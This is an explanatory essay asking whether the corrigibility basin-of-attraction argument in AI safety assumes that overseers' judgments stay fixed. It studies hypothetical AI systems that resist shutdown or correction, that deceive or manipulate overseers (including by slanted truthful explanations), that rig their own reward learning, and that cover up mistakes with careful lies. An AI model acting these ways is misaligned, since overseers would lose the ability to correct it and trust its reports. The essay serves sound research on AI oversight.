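# Does the Corrigibility Basin Argument Assume That Overseers' Judgments Stay Fixed?

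## Corrigibility and the argument for a basin of attraction

Corrigibility is the disposition of an AI system to help the people in charge of it understand, correct, redirect and shut it down. AI safety researchers took up the idea in the mid-2010s because they worried that a capable enough system might be able to stop its builders from changing it. Builders will want to make changes because nobody expects to specify the goals of a very capable AI perfectly at the first attempt. The overseer is the person or group whose corrections the AI should accept.

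In 2017 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that corrigibility has the further advantage that designers need not achieve it perfectly to get an acceptable result, because an AI that is only roughly corrigible will help its overseer find and fix what is wrong with it. This is the basin argument, which grew out of a narrower debate about off-switches.

### The narrow sense

The term comes from *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), a workshop paper by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. MIRI had released the paper in October 2014, presenting it as describing a new problem area (*New paper*, 2014).

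The problem starts from a standard picture of a rational agent, which maximizes the expected value of a utility function U, a numerical score over outcomes. Suppose the programmers meant to give the agent a different function, U\*, and now want to make the change. A future self that pursues U\* will achieve less U, so the agent has a reason to prevent the change, for example by deceiving its programmers, even if it understands that they made a mistake.

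Soares and colleagues set four requirements for a corrigible agent. It must tolerate, and preferably assist, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should repair broken safety measures, or at least report them. It must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it as it modifies itself or builds new systems, so it may create only corrigible successors.

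Most of their paper deals with a miniature of the problem, an agent with a shutdown button. The obvious design gives the agent its normal utility if nobody presses the button, and a fixed reward c for shutting down if somebody does. Now let the agent choose between an ordinary action and a manipulative one that makes a press less likely. Call q the probability of no press after the ordinary action, d the amount by which manipulation raises that probability, k what the manipulation costs in normal utility, and v the normal utility that remains after paying the cost. The manipulative action has the higher expected utility whenever

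d × (v − c) > q × k.

In an invented example, the shutdown button has an even chance of being pressed, and the agent gets a utility of 10 if it is not. Manipulating the programmers raises the chance of no press from 50 to 90 percent but lowers that utility to 9. The agent then gains by manipulating them if the shutdown reward is below 7.75. A very large reward has the opposite defect, because the agent gains by getting its own button pressed, if necessary by frightening the programmers into it. In this example, a reward of exactly 10, equal to the best the agent could get by carrying on, removes both incentives. Soares and colleagues did not find a utility function that met all their requirements, and they described the problem as wide open.

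This shutdown-centered sense is still in use. Nayebi (2026) restates the 2015 requirements as his definition, beginning with willing shutdown. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, describe corrigibility as following a human overseer's instructions "without inappropriately influencing them". Both the 2015 list and Carey and Everitt's definition stipulate restraint from manipulation in a separate clause.

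### Christiano's broad sense

Christiano (2017) uses the word "corrigibility" "in the broadest possible sense". His blog post has the same title as the 2015 paper, *Corrigibility*, and opens with the warning "rambling". He credits the concept to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the 2015 paper, and the name to Robert Miles. He defines corrigibility by listing things he would like AI systems to help him do. He wants help checking that he has built the right AI, fixing his errors if he hasn't, keeping track of what the AI is doing, deciding more wisely and getting clearer about his own preferences. He also wants help acquiring resources, keeping effective control of them, and ensuring that his AI systems continue to do all of this.

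An AI could satisfy the narrow definition by not interfering when someone tries to shut it down. Under the broad definition, it must actively help its overseer. Some of that help involves clarifying her preferences, which will have some effect on what she later prefers.

Christiano proposes to get this behavior from what he calls an act-based agent, rather than by balancing rewards. An act-based agent chooses each action by the overseer's short-term preferences about that action, and has no long-term goal of its own to protect. The clearest example is the approval-directed agent, which he described in an earlier essay, *Approval directed agents*. In that essay, an AI named Arthur estimates how highly a human overseer named Hugh would rate each available action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. In the 2017 post, the question becomes "how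 happy would you be if I did a?", where a is the action.

Hugh does not have to rate each action himself. Arthur predicts how Hugh would rate it, on a scale from 0 to 1, if he understood the situation and had a few hours to think. Christiano acknowledges that this limits Arthur to actions that look good to both of them, so Arthur will not play a brilliant chess move if Hugh would never see its point. Christiano hopes to raise this limit by letting Hugh have assistants and computers, including other AI systems, in the imagined rating. The advantage is that errors tend to be mild. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions carelessly, Christiano expects Arthur to behave "lackadaisically", whereas a goal-directed system with a slightly wrong goal would have a motive to hide the error.

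Byrnes (2026), in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, distinguishes approval-directed agents from agents that try to collect high ratings. An agent that maximizes the human's eventual evaluation will deceive or brainwash the human if that produces a better score. An approval-directed agent submits its plan to the human as he is now, who, before any brainwashing, gives a low mark to a plan to brainwash him. Byrnes doubts that Christiano's proposed training methods would work, but thinks this part of the idea is worth rescuing. He also points out that no human can inspect the billions of plans involved, so a learned substitute has to do it, and problems start where its judgments differ from the human's.

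An agent of this kind needs no special machinery to be corrigible. Christiano writes that it turns off at the press of a button "because that's what the overseer prefers". He calls an agent benign if it optimizes in accordance with our preferences. If the overseer is on average unhappy with how corrigible a benign act-based agent is, the agent has by construction misjudged her short-term preferences, and he thinks this particular misjudgment is unlikely. Even without an accurate model of a human, an agent can predict that she wants it to stop when she presses "off" and that she does not want it to lie to her.

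### Why shared values are not enough

An apparently simpler approach is to give the AI the overseer's long-term values, so that it accepts correction as a means to their shared ends. Christiano thinks this kind of corrigibility would break as soon as the AI's values diverged even slightly from the overseer's.

An AI might share its overseer's values except that it puts a little more weight on economic growth than she would on reflection. While it is still learning from her, it has good reason to listen. Once it is confident in its own view, a correction that restores her weighting would make the future worse according to its values, so it has an incentive to prevent the correction. Christiano calls the two "adversaries", even though they agree about nearly everything. He sees the same danger in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a framework in which the AI treats human values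 as unknown and infers them from human behavior. He argues that the AI's model of people will inevitably be misspecified, so the values it infers will quite likely differ slightly from what the overseer would conclude on reflection, and that this small difference is enough to make them adversaries.

He and the MIRI group agree on this point. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that is uncertain about its goal but instructed to maximize people's internal satisfaction. It would try to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but would still resist anyone who tried to turn it off to stop it from drugging people.

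An act-based agent avoids this problem because its errors do not spread in the same way. It may misjudge how much its overseer cares about growth, and choose some poor actions as a result, but its prediction that she wants the off-button to work does not depend on that judgment.

### The basin

The phrase "basin of attraction" comes from the mathematics of dynamical systems, which are systems whose state changes over time according to some rule. An attractor is a state, or set of states, toward which the system tends. Its basin is the set of all starting points from which the system ends up there. The Santa Fe Institute's glossary entry *basin of attraction* compares it to a drainage basin, where all the surface water flows toward the point of lowest elevation. Rain that falls anywhere inside the surrounding ridge reaches the same river.

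In Christiano's use, the landscape is the space of possible AI designs, and movement across it is the process by which people and AI systems revise those designs and build new ones. His claim is that roughly corrigible designs all lie inside one wide basin, with acceptable outcomes at the bottom. He gives the reasoning in a few paragraphs of the 2017 post, which come to this:

1. In general, an agent prefers to build other agents that share its own preferences. If it has inherited a distorted version of the overseer's preferences, the distortion will persist in its successors, and may get worse if they also fail to pass on their values correctly.
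2. A corrigible agent prefers to build agents that share the overseer's preferences, even while its own still differ from them.
3. An agent that knows the overseer's preferences only approximately can still tell that the overseer would want the approximation to get better rather than worse.
4. So a corrigible agent with a flawed picture of its overseer will work to correct that picture, both in itself and in the systems it helps to design.

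If the argument is right, a neighborhood of imperfect designs moves toward the same acceptable outcome. Designers have to come close enough for the AI to be corrigible, but they don't have to give it an exact copy of humanity's values or philosophical views.

The first premise describes the ordinary case, in which errors reproduce themselves. The second is close to true by definition, since an agent that preferred to pass on its own distortions would hardly count as corrigible in the broad sense. The argument therefore depends mostly on the third, which is appealing because it requires so little of the AI. A system could be mistaken about its overseer's taste in almost everything and still predict correctly that she would want those mistakes fixed. On this account, the basin of attraction exists because the overseer wants a better AI and the AI acts on that wish.

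Christiano thinks that a series of corrigible AI systems that design their own successors would be walking along the bottom of a ravine. A stumble to one side brings them back to the middle, unless they "jump to a completely different part of the landscape". On the usual pessimistic view, AI systems that design their own successors are walking along a balance beam, "off of which they could fall at any moment".

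He applies the same reasoning to amplification, his proposal for building stronger AI by combining weaker agents into a compound one. The compound agent's values may drift with each round. But unless the drift is large enough to destroy corrigibility, the agent will keep trying to notice and manage the drift. Safety researchers could then guard against separate failures instead of having to treat every small perturbation as a threat.

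Gillen (2025), in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, observes that under the older MIRI conception, engineers must get corrigibility right in advance and can then use it to repair everything else by trial and error. In Christiano's version, and in a later one by Max Harms, those repairs also improve corrigibility itself. Gillen criticizes the basin idea but reports that it motivates much of "prosaic" alignment research, which works with AI built by roughly present-day methods.

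Christiano calls his account "a bit of a simplification" and "not at all formal". He concedes that some small changes to a mind would undoubtedly push it out of the basin, so the engineering task is to choose a kind of agent whose likely successors stay inside. He believes that act-based agents meet this condition, based on the informal argument about easy predictions.

That argument applies mostly to situations like those the AI met in training, and it sets aside whether a learned predictor of the overseer's preferences will stay reliable in other situations. His best hope there is adversarial training, which means deliberately searching for inputs on which the system fails and training on them. He grants that learned corrigibility does not adequately protect against a failure of the learning itself. The reliability question is important because a predictor that fails in new situations could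 undermine premise 3.

The other gap is that premises 2 and 3 refer to the overseer's preferences, but the post never specifies at what time. Christiano comes closer to addressing this in the essay on approval-directed agents. He notes that such agents will want their overseers to become wiser and better informed, and adds: "The overseer is not stable, but the overseer's values are." He also worries that very long reflection might alter a person's priorities, which is one reason he gives Hugh a few hours rather than a thousand years. But Hugh's few hours are imaginary, whereas a real overseer would work with the AI for years, taking its advice, learning about the world through its reports, and correcting it with judgment it had helped to form. Does the slope still lead to an acceptable place if the preferences that define it change along the way, partly because of the AI?

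## What exactly would have to stay fixed

Christiano's argument treats the overseer as the place the AI moves toward, so it is natural to ask whether that place has to stay still. The overseer's judgment includes what she currently prefers and believes, and also her ability to tell whether the AI is at fault. A critic who says that the argument assumes a fixed judgment could have any of these conditions in mind:

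1. Constancy: her judgment never changes.
2. Independence: her judgment changes, but not because of the AI.
3. Endorsement: her judgment changes, possibly because of the AI, but only in ways that she endorses now, before the change happens.
4. Competence: her judgment stays good enough to detect the flaws that remain in the AI.

An overseer who grows more cautious with age, for reasons unrelated to her AI, meets the independence condition but not the constancy condition. If she asks the AI to teach her moral philosophy and this changes her mind, she fails the independence condition but may still meet the endorsement condition.

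The word "now" matters in the endorsement condition because, if approval after the fact were enough, any influence strong enough to win a person over would pass the test. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily. The assistant aims at her future satisfaction, and has learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than constant encouragement to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly and feeling truly satisfied. She approves of the change afterwards, though she might have been horrified by it when she made the request.

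Fixed judgments guarantee independence and endorsement, because there is no change for the AI to cause or for the overseer to object to. They do not guarantee competence, and they make it harder to maintain in the long run. Byrnes imagines an AI trying to invent futuristic nanotechnology that considers exploring "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances", an invented term. The human cannot currently rate this plan because she has no idea what the term means. An overseer who never learned anything would meet more and more plans she could not rate as her AI improved.

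### Testing the premises

Premise 1 of the basin argument, about what agents in general prefer to build, requires nothing of the overseer.

Premise 2, that a corrigible agent wants its successors to share the overseer's preferences, doesn't require those preferences to stay constant. The premise makes the overseer the common reference for a whole line of AI systems, but if her preferences change, the next successor can look again at what she prefers. Premise 2 doesn't require independence or endorsement either. An AI that had talked its overseer into a new opinion would satisfy the premise by building successors that shared that opinion.

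For Premise 3 to hold, the overseer must keep wanting the AI to understand her correctly, though everything else about her could change. If she came to trust the AI so completely that she no longer cared whether anyone checked its understanding of her, Premise 3 would fail. The endorsement condition might not prevent this, since her trust could have grown in small steps, each of which she welcomed.

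The argument relies on the overseer's competence when it concludes that the AI will work to correct its picture of her. The AI can predict some of the errors in that picture, but it depends on her to correct the others, and she can't correct errors she can't see. Gillen raises a further worry about this step in Max Harms's version of the argument. When an AI and a human design the next AI together, the only thing stopping the current AI from "fixing" the new one to suit itself is that the human doesn't want it to. Gillen thinks this creates "a strong incentive to allow or encourage the human to make certain mistakes". Harms hopes to block that incentive with a separate preference against manipulation.

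So the claim that the AI converges to the overseer requires competence and the persistence of one particular wish, but not constancy, independence or endorsement.

### Convergence and acceptable outcomes

Christiano claims in his 2017 post that the basin leads "towards acceptable outcomes". This is a stronger claim than convergence to the overseer, because an AI could converge perfectly to an overseer whose own views lead to terrible outcomes.

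Wei Dai, an independent writer on AI safety and philosophy, makes this point in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022). He observes that an overseer and her corrigible AI together form an agent that may have a distorted version of the overseer's true values. (He assumes that people can be wrong about their own values, which some philosophers would dispute.) She might give too much weight to the religion or ideology of her time. She might have poor meta-preferences, or preferences about how her preferences should change. For example, many powerful people favor advisers who reinforce what they already believe. Or she might not know which exotic experiences or modifications to her own mind are safe.

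Dai concludes that a corrigible AI is safe only if there is another basin around the overseer's true values, so that the human and the AI could start with a distorted version of those values and correct it together. He argues that this basin would also help an AI that tries to learn human values directly, since it too could start from an approximation. Corrigibility would then lose much of the advantage that Christiano claimed for it.

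A commenter replied that mistakes like these are tolerable unless something makes them permanent, and that a corrigible AI focuses on preventing that, whereas an AI that acts on its best guess at human values might make that guess permanent. Someone answered in the same thread that an overseer with bad meta-preferences could make her mistakes permanent with a corrigible AI's help. If an AI had learned her values instead, people could at least inspect the meta-preferences it had learned and notice that they were dangerous. Neither side offered more than a plausible story about which design is riskier. But Dai's main point doesn't depend on that comparison, and it holds even if the overseer's judgments stay fixed, because they can be permanently wrong.

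Acceptability therefore requires that the overseer's judgment be good to begin with or change for the better. Requiring her to endorse the changes is the obvious way to secure improvement, but her endorsement is only as reliable as her present standards for changing her mind. It can also fail over many steps, because she could endorse each step when she came to it even though she would have refused the whole sequence at the start. A commenter on Christiano's post argued that to show an act-based agent is safe, one would have to prove that no series of actions leads from today's world to a terrible one with each action preferred in the situation that the previous action created. The commenter doubted that this was realistic.

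### The original overseer or the current one

The problem of timing came up in 2018, in a discussion of *The limits of corrigibility*, a post by Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the 2015 paper on corrigibility. Armstrong (2018) imagines a valet whose employer, an ageing billionaire, is deciding how to divide his money among his grandnephews. The billionaire asks for the family photo albums but won't have time to look at everything, so the valet could influence the will in one grandnephew's favour by putting the best pictures of him on top. A corrigible valet would choose a representative selection.

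Armstrong then supposes that the billionaire is going senile. The billionaire partly knows this, and wants the valet to help him decide as he would have in his prime. But he underestimates how senile he has become, and is seriously mistaken about what he was like in his prime. Armstrong asks which version of the billionaire the valet should keep in control: the man as he is, as he was, or as he now imagines he was.

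In the comments, Dai applied the question to Christiano's basin. Suppose an AI honestly offers to explain the arguments for and against valuing X. It answers every question truthfully, but its understanding of moral philosophy is slightly biased, and the user ends up convinced to value the wrong thing. Dai asked whether the AI should now be corrigible to the user as they were before the conversation or as they are now.

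If the AI is meant to be corrigible to the original user, Dai sees no basin of attraction, because nothing pushes the AI back toward what that user believed. The corrections come from the current user, who has changed his mind and now agrees with the AI, so he wouldn't correct it if it were wrong about what he used to believe.

If the answer is the current user, there may well be a basin, since he will keep correcting the AI toward his own views. But Dai thinks this basin is less useful than it sounds, because it has become "a moving target which can be pushed around by the AI".

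Christiano replied, "Definitely current user", and agreed with Dai that this was the only way to have a basin of attraction. He also accepted that the AI could shift the user's values, and said the goal was for it to do so in the way the user wants. In effect, he gives up constancy and independence and relies on endorsement. His argument therefore allows the overseer's judgments to change, but assumes that an AI which changes them will do so as she wishes and understands her well enough to know what that is.

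### The same choice in formal models

Carroll and colleagues give a mathematical version of the choice. In reinforcement learning, a standard way to train AI systems, an agent learns to collect as much numerical reward as it can, and the rule that assigns the reward normally stays the same. Carroll and colleagues let the rule depend on the person's cognitive state, written θ, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's actions can change θ, and a person in a different state may give the same action a different reward. If R(θ, t) is the reward that a person in state θ would give to what happens at step t, the designer could ask the AI to maximize either of these totals:

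- initial reward: the sum over all steps of R(θ₀, t), where θ₀ is her state at the start;
- real-time reward: the sum over all steps of R(θₜ, t), where θₜ is her state at step t.

Initial reward corresponds to Dai's original user, and real-time reward to his current user. The paper's example concerns a man named Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories but would want more of them once the AI had exposed him to some. Under real-time reward, the AI loses 100 points for the first exposure, because Bob still hates it, but gains 100 for each later one. Over any run of more than two steps, the best policy is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keep him one. Initial reward removes this incentive. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns his preferences, and later recovers by chance, the AI will turn him back into one.

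This last result complicates Dai's claim that nothing pulls a persuaded user back, since the AI in the example does pull Bob toward his original state. But Carroll and colleagues give their AI Bob's exact original preferences, while the basin argument concerns an AI that is partly wrong about what its overseer wants. Such an AI would pull her toward its mistaken picture of what she originally wanted.

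The Bob example also doesn't show that Christiano's act-based agents would have an incentive to influence anyone. Bob's AI adds up reward over the whole run, so later gains can outweigh an early loss, whereas an act-based agent has no long-run total to raise. Carroll and colleagues distinguish influence from an incentive to influence. By their definitions, an AI influences a person if the probabilities of how her states develop differ from what they would have been had the AI always done nothing, and an objective gives the AI an incentive to influence her only if every policy that is optimal for that objective influences her. An act-based agent may lack this incentive and still influence people a great deal, because it answers questions all day.

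The independence condition is very restrictive because it forbids influence whatever the motive. Carroll and colleagues examine an objective that maximizes real-time reward on the condition that the person's states develop just as they would have without the AI. In most of their examples, the only optimal policy under this objective is to do nothing. They compare eight objectives and find that each one either tends to cause undesirable influence or leads to behavior too cautious to be practical. They also note that influence is sometimes the main purpose of the AI, as with a teaching assistant or a therapy chatbot. An overseer who wants her AI to explain things to her is asking it to influence her, so she can't also require independence.

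In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) start from the AI's side and ask when an agent that is learning its goal is really learning. They describe a child who will become a banker or a doctor depending on what a parent advises. Banking earns reward more easily, 10 points against 1 for medicine. If the parents are sure to agree, asking either one reveals a fact that was already settled, and Armstrong and colleagues call the process uninfluenceable. But if the mother will certainly say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child chooses a career by choosing whom to ask, and the process is called riggable.

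Corrigibility to the current user is riggable in this sense whenever the AI can foresee that the user's preferences will depend on how it explains a question. An AI with no stake in the result would have no reason to exploit this, but it still has to explain the question in some way, and its explanation will affect what the user later prefers.

Armstrong and colleagues add an example in which an agent manipulates what it learns without changing the odds of each possible goal. A coin toss decides whether the agent will play white or black at chess, and it is meant to be rewarded for winning. Before the toss, the agent swaps the rewards so that it is rewarded for losing, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. The chance that its goal will be a win for white is one half with or without the swap, so a test that looked only at average results would not detect the swap.

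### When the overseer is several people

The 2017 argument describes a single overseer, but Christiano's training scheme has two separate roles for people. Some train the AI to reason corrigibly, and users then ask the trained AI for help. In another exchange, Dai pointed out that the basin argument seems to rely on one person being the trainer, the target of corrigibility and the source of the preferences. He asked whether the argument still applies when these are different people.

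Christiano replied that he usually pictures the overseer as something like a Google engineer and the user as a visitor to Google's website. During training, the engineer asks what the AI should do to be corrigible to the customer it is working for. Corrigibility to the engineer leads to corrigibility to the customer only if the engineer has suitable motives, and Christiano thought imperfect motives would probably make the AI imperfectly corrigible. Dai added that this must be a limited kind of corrigibility. The word originally meant that an AI would let people modify or halt it, and a company's AI will not let a customer do either.

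When the roles are separate, each condition matters most for a different group. Competence matters most in the engineers, because their corrections shape the AI. A company can select and train them, and could limit how much the AI gets to persuade them. Endorsement matters most in the customers, whose values the AI may shift during ordinary use, and the company can't replace them with trained staff. The engineers might not detect such a shift if they check whether the AI is serving a customer's current wishes, because it would pass even if it had changed those wishes.

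Premise 3 also becomes less certain. The customer presumably wants the AI to understand her better, but the AI acts on the engineer's wishes, and an engineer whose employer profits from a particular mistake about her may not want the same thing.

### A worked example

The following model is an illustration made for this text, and is far simpler than any real relationship between a person and an AI. Let a be the AI's position on some question and h the overseer's, both measured on the same scale. At each step the AI moves a fraction k of the way toward the overseer, because she corrects it, and the overseer moves a fraction m of the way toward the AI, because it influences her. The new positions are

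a′ = a + k(h − a)

h′ = h + m(a − h).

Subtracting one line from the other shows that each step multiplies the gap between them by 1 − k − m. If k + m lies between 0 and 1, the gap shrinks steadily toward zero. The quantity m·a + k·h meanwhile stays the same, because whatever the AI's move takes away from it, the overseer's move puts back. So if they start at a₀ and h₀, both end at

(m·a₀ + k·h₀) / (m + k).

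Suppose the AI starts at 10 and the overseer at 0. In one case the overseer corrects strongly and yields little (k = 0.4, m = 0.1). In the other she corrects weakly and yields a lot (k = 0.1, m = 0.4).

| Step | AI, strong correction | Overseer, strong correction | AI, weak correction | Overseer, weak correction | Gap in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 9 | 4 | 5 |
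| 2 | 4 | 1.5 | 8.5 | 6 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.75 | 8.25 | 7 | 1.25 |
| End | 2 | 2 | 8 | 8 | 0 |

The gap between the AI and its overseer halves at every step in both cases, so measuring only the gap would not distinguish them. Yet one pair settles at 2, near where the overseer began, and the other at 8, near where the AI began.

If the overseer's judgments stay fixed, m = 0, and the AI moves all the way to the overseer's starting point at 0, as the word "basin" suggests. If k = 0, the overseer has lost the competence to correct anything but is still open to influence. The two again reach perfect agreement, but at 10, where the AI started. When both can move, they move toward agreement, but every point where a equals h is a resting point. Which one they reach depends on their starting positions and relative influence.

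If we add a small constant push, b = 0.1, to the overseer's position at each step of the strong-correction case, the gap no longer closes completely. The push might represent a slight bias, always in the same direction, in how the AI presents arguments. The gap settles at b / (k + m) = 0.2, with the overseer slightly ahead and the AI following her. From then on, both positions rise by k × 0.2 = 0.08 a step indefinitely. After a hundred steps, the overseer is at about 10, where the AI's original error was, and the AI, which has tracked her closely for nearly all that time, is 0.2 behind her.

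The push would have the same effect if it came from fashion or other people, and the AI would then be following a change it didn't cause. The equations don't include the source of the push, so we can't use them to tell whether the independence condition holds. They also treat k and m as constants, though a real overseer might notice that she was drifting and become more guarded. She might even set m herself by telling the AI how much she wants it to argue with her, which is closer to what Christiano has in mind. The single number h also combines her values, her beliefs and her ability to spot mistakes, which could change in different directions.

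Most importantly, the model leaves out that some of the change in h is learning. Suppose the scale measures beliefs about how dangerous a drug is, and the AI's starting position of 10 is correct. An overseer who ends at 8 has done better than one who ends at 2, and the best outcome is for her to adopt the AI's position completely and not correct it at all. Carroll and colleagues notice that the AI's influence in the Bob example can likewise seem desirable if the same mathematics is used to describe a different story.

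## The defenders' case that a corrigible AI will not manipulate its overseer

Christiano accepts that an AI may change its overseer's values, as long as it does so in the way she wants. The 2015 definition of corrigibility guards against unwanted changes by separately requiring that the AI not manipulate or deceive its programmers. Christiano thinks an act-based agent doesn't need this requirement, because the overseer doesn't want to be manipulated and the agent acts on what she wants.

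### From present wishes to a rule against manipulation

In the comments on Armstrong's post, Christiano said that if someone asked whether he wanted his AI to try to make him value X "unbeknownst to you", he would say no, however pleasant the conversation. Most people would presumably say the same. An act-based agent considering such a conversation has to predict how its overseer would feel about it, and if it correctly predicts that the overseer would object, it will do something else.

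Christiano argued in a 2017 post that an agent considering manipulation can easily predict that its overseer would object. An agent that considers an action "precisely because it is manipulative" must already have worked out that the action will mislead her, so it only needs to predict that she would mind. Christiano disagreed with Yudkowsky's suggestion that such judgments only look easy to humans. He thinks it is objectively easier to judge from a description whether a plan misleads someone than to devise a plan that does.

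He also expects the prediction to improve as AI does, because a more intelligent agent is less likely to misjudge its overseer. If developers can soon build systems that predict her well enough to be corrigible, he expects their superintelligent successors to do the same. Developers would also see a lot of evidence on this long before the stakes became extreme. He makes a similar argument about cruder errors in Arbital's *Act based agents*, where he writes that an AI needs only "the vaguest understanding of humans" to guess that its user would not approve of being killed.

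People disagree far more about where persuasion becomes manipulation than about what counts as killing. But a plan to deceive is clearly manipulation, and the derivation is strong against an agent that has one. It offers much less protection against unplanned influence. If an AI shifts its overseer's opinions merely by explaining things in the way that comes most naturally to it, it has no manipulative purpose to submit for her approval.

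### Why defenders distrust a list of prohibitions

Abram Demski's *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018) gives a reason to doubt that a separate clause would work well. A system that learns from examples what a successful bridge looks like through its camera could satisfy its goal by playing a video of a bridge in front of the lens. The designers could add training examples that mark this trick as a failure, but they can't think of every trick in advance, and their list stays the same as the system gets smarter.

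Demski prefers to change what evaluates the plans. An agent that tries to predict and maximize its reward has an incentive to tamper with whatever supplies the reward, a failure known as wireheading. The incentive disappears if the agent scores each plan with its current goal, because that goal gives a low score to a plan to rewrite it. Demski calls tampering with the reward source the easy problem. In the hard problem, the agent would tamper with the human who judges its results, and Demski sees approval-directed agents as the analogous solution.

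If he is right, a clause against manipulation has the same weakness as the extra bridge examples. A clever enough system may find a form of influence that the clause doesn't cover, whereas an agent that judges a plan by what its overseer would think of it will reject tricks that nobody listed. Demski thinks problems would remain, because agents that plan ahead have obvious advantages over agents that don't. He also expects that after a good change of perspective, designers will still be making new patches, but at a higher level.

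Byrnes offers human pride as evidence that a capable mind can work in this way. Suppose that Alex greatly admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex wants Hugh's approval, and could get it by tricking Hugh into believing that Alex is honest. But while he is still considering the plan, Alex imagines Hugh being appalled by it, so the plan seems bad to Alex too. Byrnes attributes this to a hypothesized innate drive, which he calls "Approval Reward", and suggests that an engineer might be able to build something similar into an AI whose design resembles the brain.

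The comparison shows that the mechanism is compatible with general intelligence, but people who sincerely take pride in their honesty sometimes lie. Byrnes admits that Alex might go ahead with the trick if other considerations outweighed his distaste. An approval-directed agent in Christiano's sense is supposed to have no other considerations, so the defence depends on training leaving none behind. Alex is also guided by his own idea of Hugh. A commenter asked what would correct that idea if it drifted from what is actually good, and Byrnes replied that he was not offering a plan for building such an AI.

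### The questioning test

Armstrong argued that if an AI could convince anyone of anything in a gentle, enjoyable hour, nobody could write a complete list of the behaviors it must avoid. Christiano answered with a test that doesn't require such a list. The overseer asks the AI, "What are you trying to achieve in this conversation?" If it replies that it wants to get her to believe X, she tells it that it has misunderstood her, that she doesn't endorse attempts to influence her beliefs this way, and that it should be conservative about making them. The AI then changes its behavior. Christiano says this exchange is why corrigibility looks to him like a basin of attraction.

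An AI that meant to keep manipulating its overseer would have to lie about its purpose or ignore a direct instruction, and either would be a more brazen failure than the original influence. The overseer can also ask related questions and look for inconsistencies. To avoid being caught, the AI would have to make its other answers fit the first lie, which takes even more sophisticated planning in a clearly wrong direction. Christiano thinks that after enough questions, the overseer could tell whether the AI is behaving corrigibly or constructing "an elaborate web of lies". He believes there are no borderline cases between the two, and he hopes to define corrigibility by this difference. He thinks the definition could be reasonable even if people seldom questioned an AI this way.

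Christiano later explained the missing middle more fully. Suppose an AI breaks a valuable vase while cleaning your house. It could tell you, sweep up the pieces and keep quiet, make a feeble attempt to hide the evidence, or buy a matching vase and lie carefully to hide the swap. You would rate silence below confession, and a feeble cover-up lower still. But you would rate the perfect cover-up highest, because as far as you know nothing went wrong. Honesty and skilled lying therefore both get high ratings, with a dip between them, and an AI that strays a little from honesty gets caught and marked down. He presented this as an intuition about why corrigibility is a natural category, and did not think that any training method yet exploited the dip robustly.

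Ratings dip between honesty and manipulation only if the overseer notices small departures from honesty. She probably would in the vase example, because a clumsy cover-up leaves evidence. But a slight slant in how an AI explains a moral question may leave no evidence, and she may rate the slanted explanation as highly as a balanced one. In that case, an AI could move from honesty to manipulation without its ratings falling along the way.

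Armstrong thought Christiano's proposal was a better version of corrigibility than others he had seen, but he replied that it is trivial to mislead people with truthful answers, especially for an AI that gains from it. If the AI helping a billionaire with his will were asked what it was trying to achieve, it "wouldn't even be a lie", Armstrong wrote, for it to say that it wanted to let him write the will to the best of his abilities, as its programming specified.

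Christiano's follow-up questions are meant for answers of this kind. The billionaire could ask whether the AI had arranged the photographs to favor anyone, and an AI that had done so would have to confess or lie outright. But he has to think to ask, and an overseer doesn't usually suspect the particular thing an AI has left out. An AI corrigible in Christiano's broad sense would volunteer the information, because keeping its overseer informed is part of that definition. The test therefore works best on an AI that is already mostly corrigible. It can also catch a clumsy manipulator, but a skilled one that answers truthfully might pass. An honest adviser whose understanding is biased would also pass, because it has nothing to confess.

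Armstrong's other reservation was that the test doesn't help much when the AI has to work out its overseer's preferences, as when someone asks it to teach him about charities. Christiano agreed that nobody had yet defined a useful concept of corrigibility or found a way to train AI that would ensure it.

### Motives and outcomes

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected to an assumption he saw behind Armstrong's whole post, that a safety property has to concern the effects of the AI's actions on the world. As Shah understands Christiano's version of corrigibility, it also concerns the AI's motives. He describes a corrigible AI as one that wants to help humans, knows that a good way to help them is to let them understand its true reasoning, and knows that it could be wrong about what they value.

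Shah applied this to the charity case. An AI would be incorrigible if it persuaded a billionaire to judge charities by their administrative costs because that would make the charities easier for the AI to evaluate. The same advice would be corrigible if the AI gave it because it had noticed that he was very frugal. Ideally, Shah added, the AI would tell him all the ways it thought it could convince him and ask which he would endorse.

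*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* makes a similar point about AI systems that follow instructions. Their safety is supposed to come mainly from motives to reject rogue actions, and hardly at all from what they want for the distant future, so the motives can be somewhat wrong in other respects without causing disaster.

On Shah's reading, a corrigible AI almost by definition won't manipulate its overseer, because an AI with an ulterior motive isn't corrigible. The difficulty is then in training a corrigible AI. Shah granted that researchers have no good definition of an AI's motivation and no good way to test for bad motives, but he thought the problem was tractable. He expected that people could train an agent and know with high confidence, though without proof, that it was corrigible.

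But good motives don't determine what happens to the person. Both versions of the adviser lead the billionaire to care about administrative costs, and he may give to the same charities either way. Shah's suggestion that the AI should ask the billionaire which kind of persuasion he endorses is valuable because it also gives him some control over the result.

### No worse than normal reflection

People's values change without AI, as they read, argue with friends and think things over. Christiano holds that an AI that influences its user's values should do so in the way the user wants, "so that we aren't at a disadvantage relative to normal reflection". He did not expect AI to eliminate moral error. Someone who has to answer a moral question in a hurry may get it wrong with or without help. An AI that understood this would, like a sensible person, be cautious about irreversible commitments and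 the risk of value drift.

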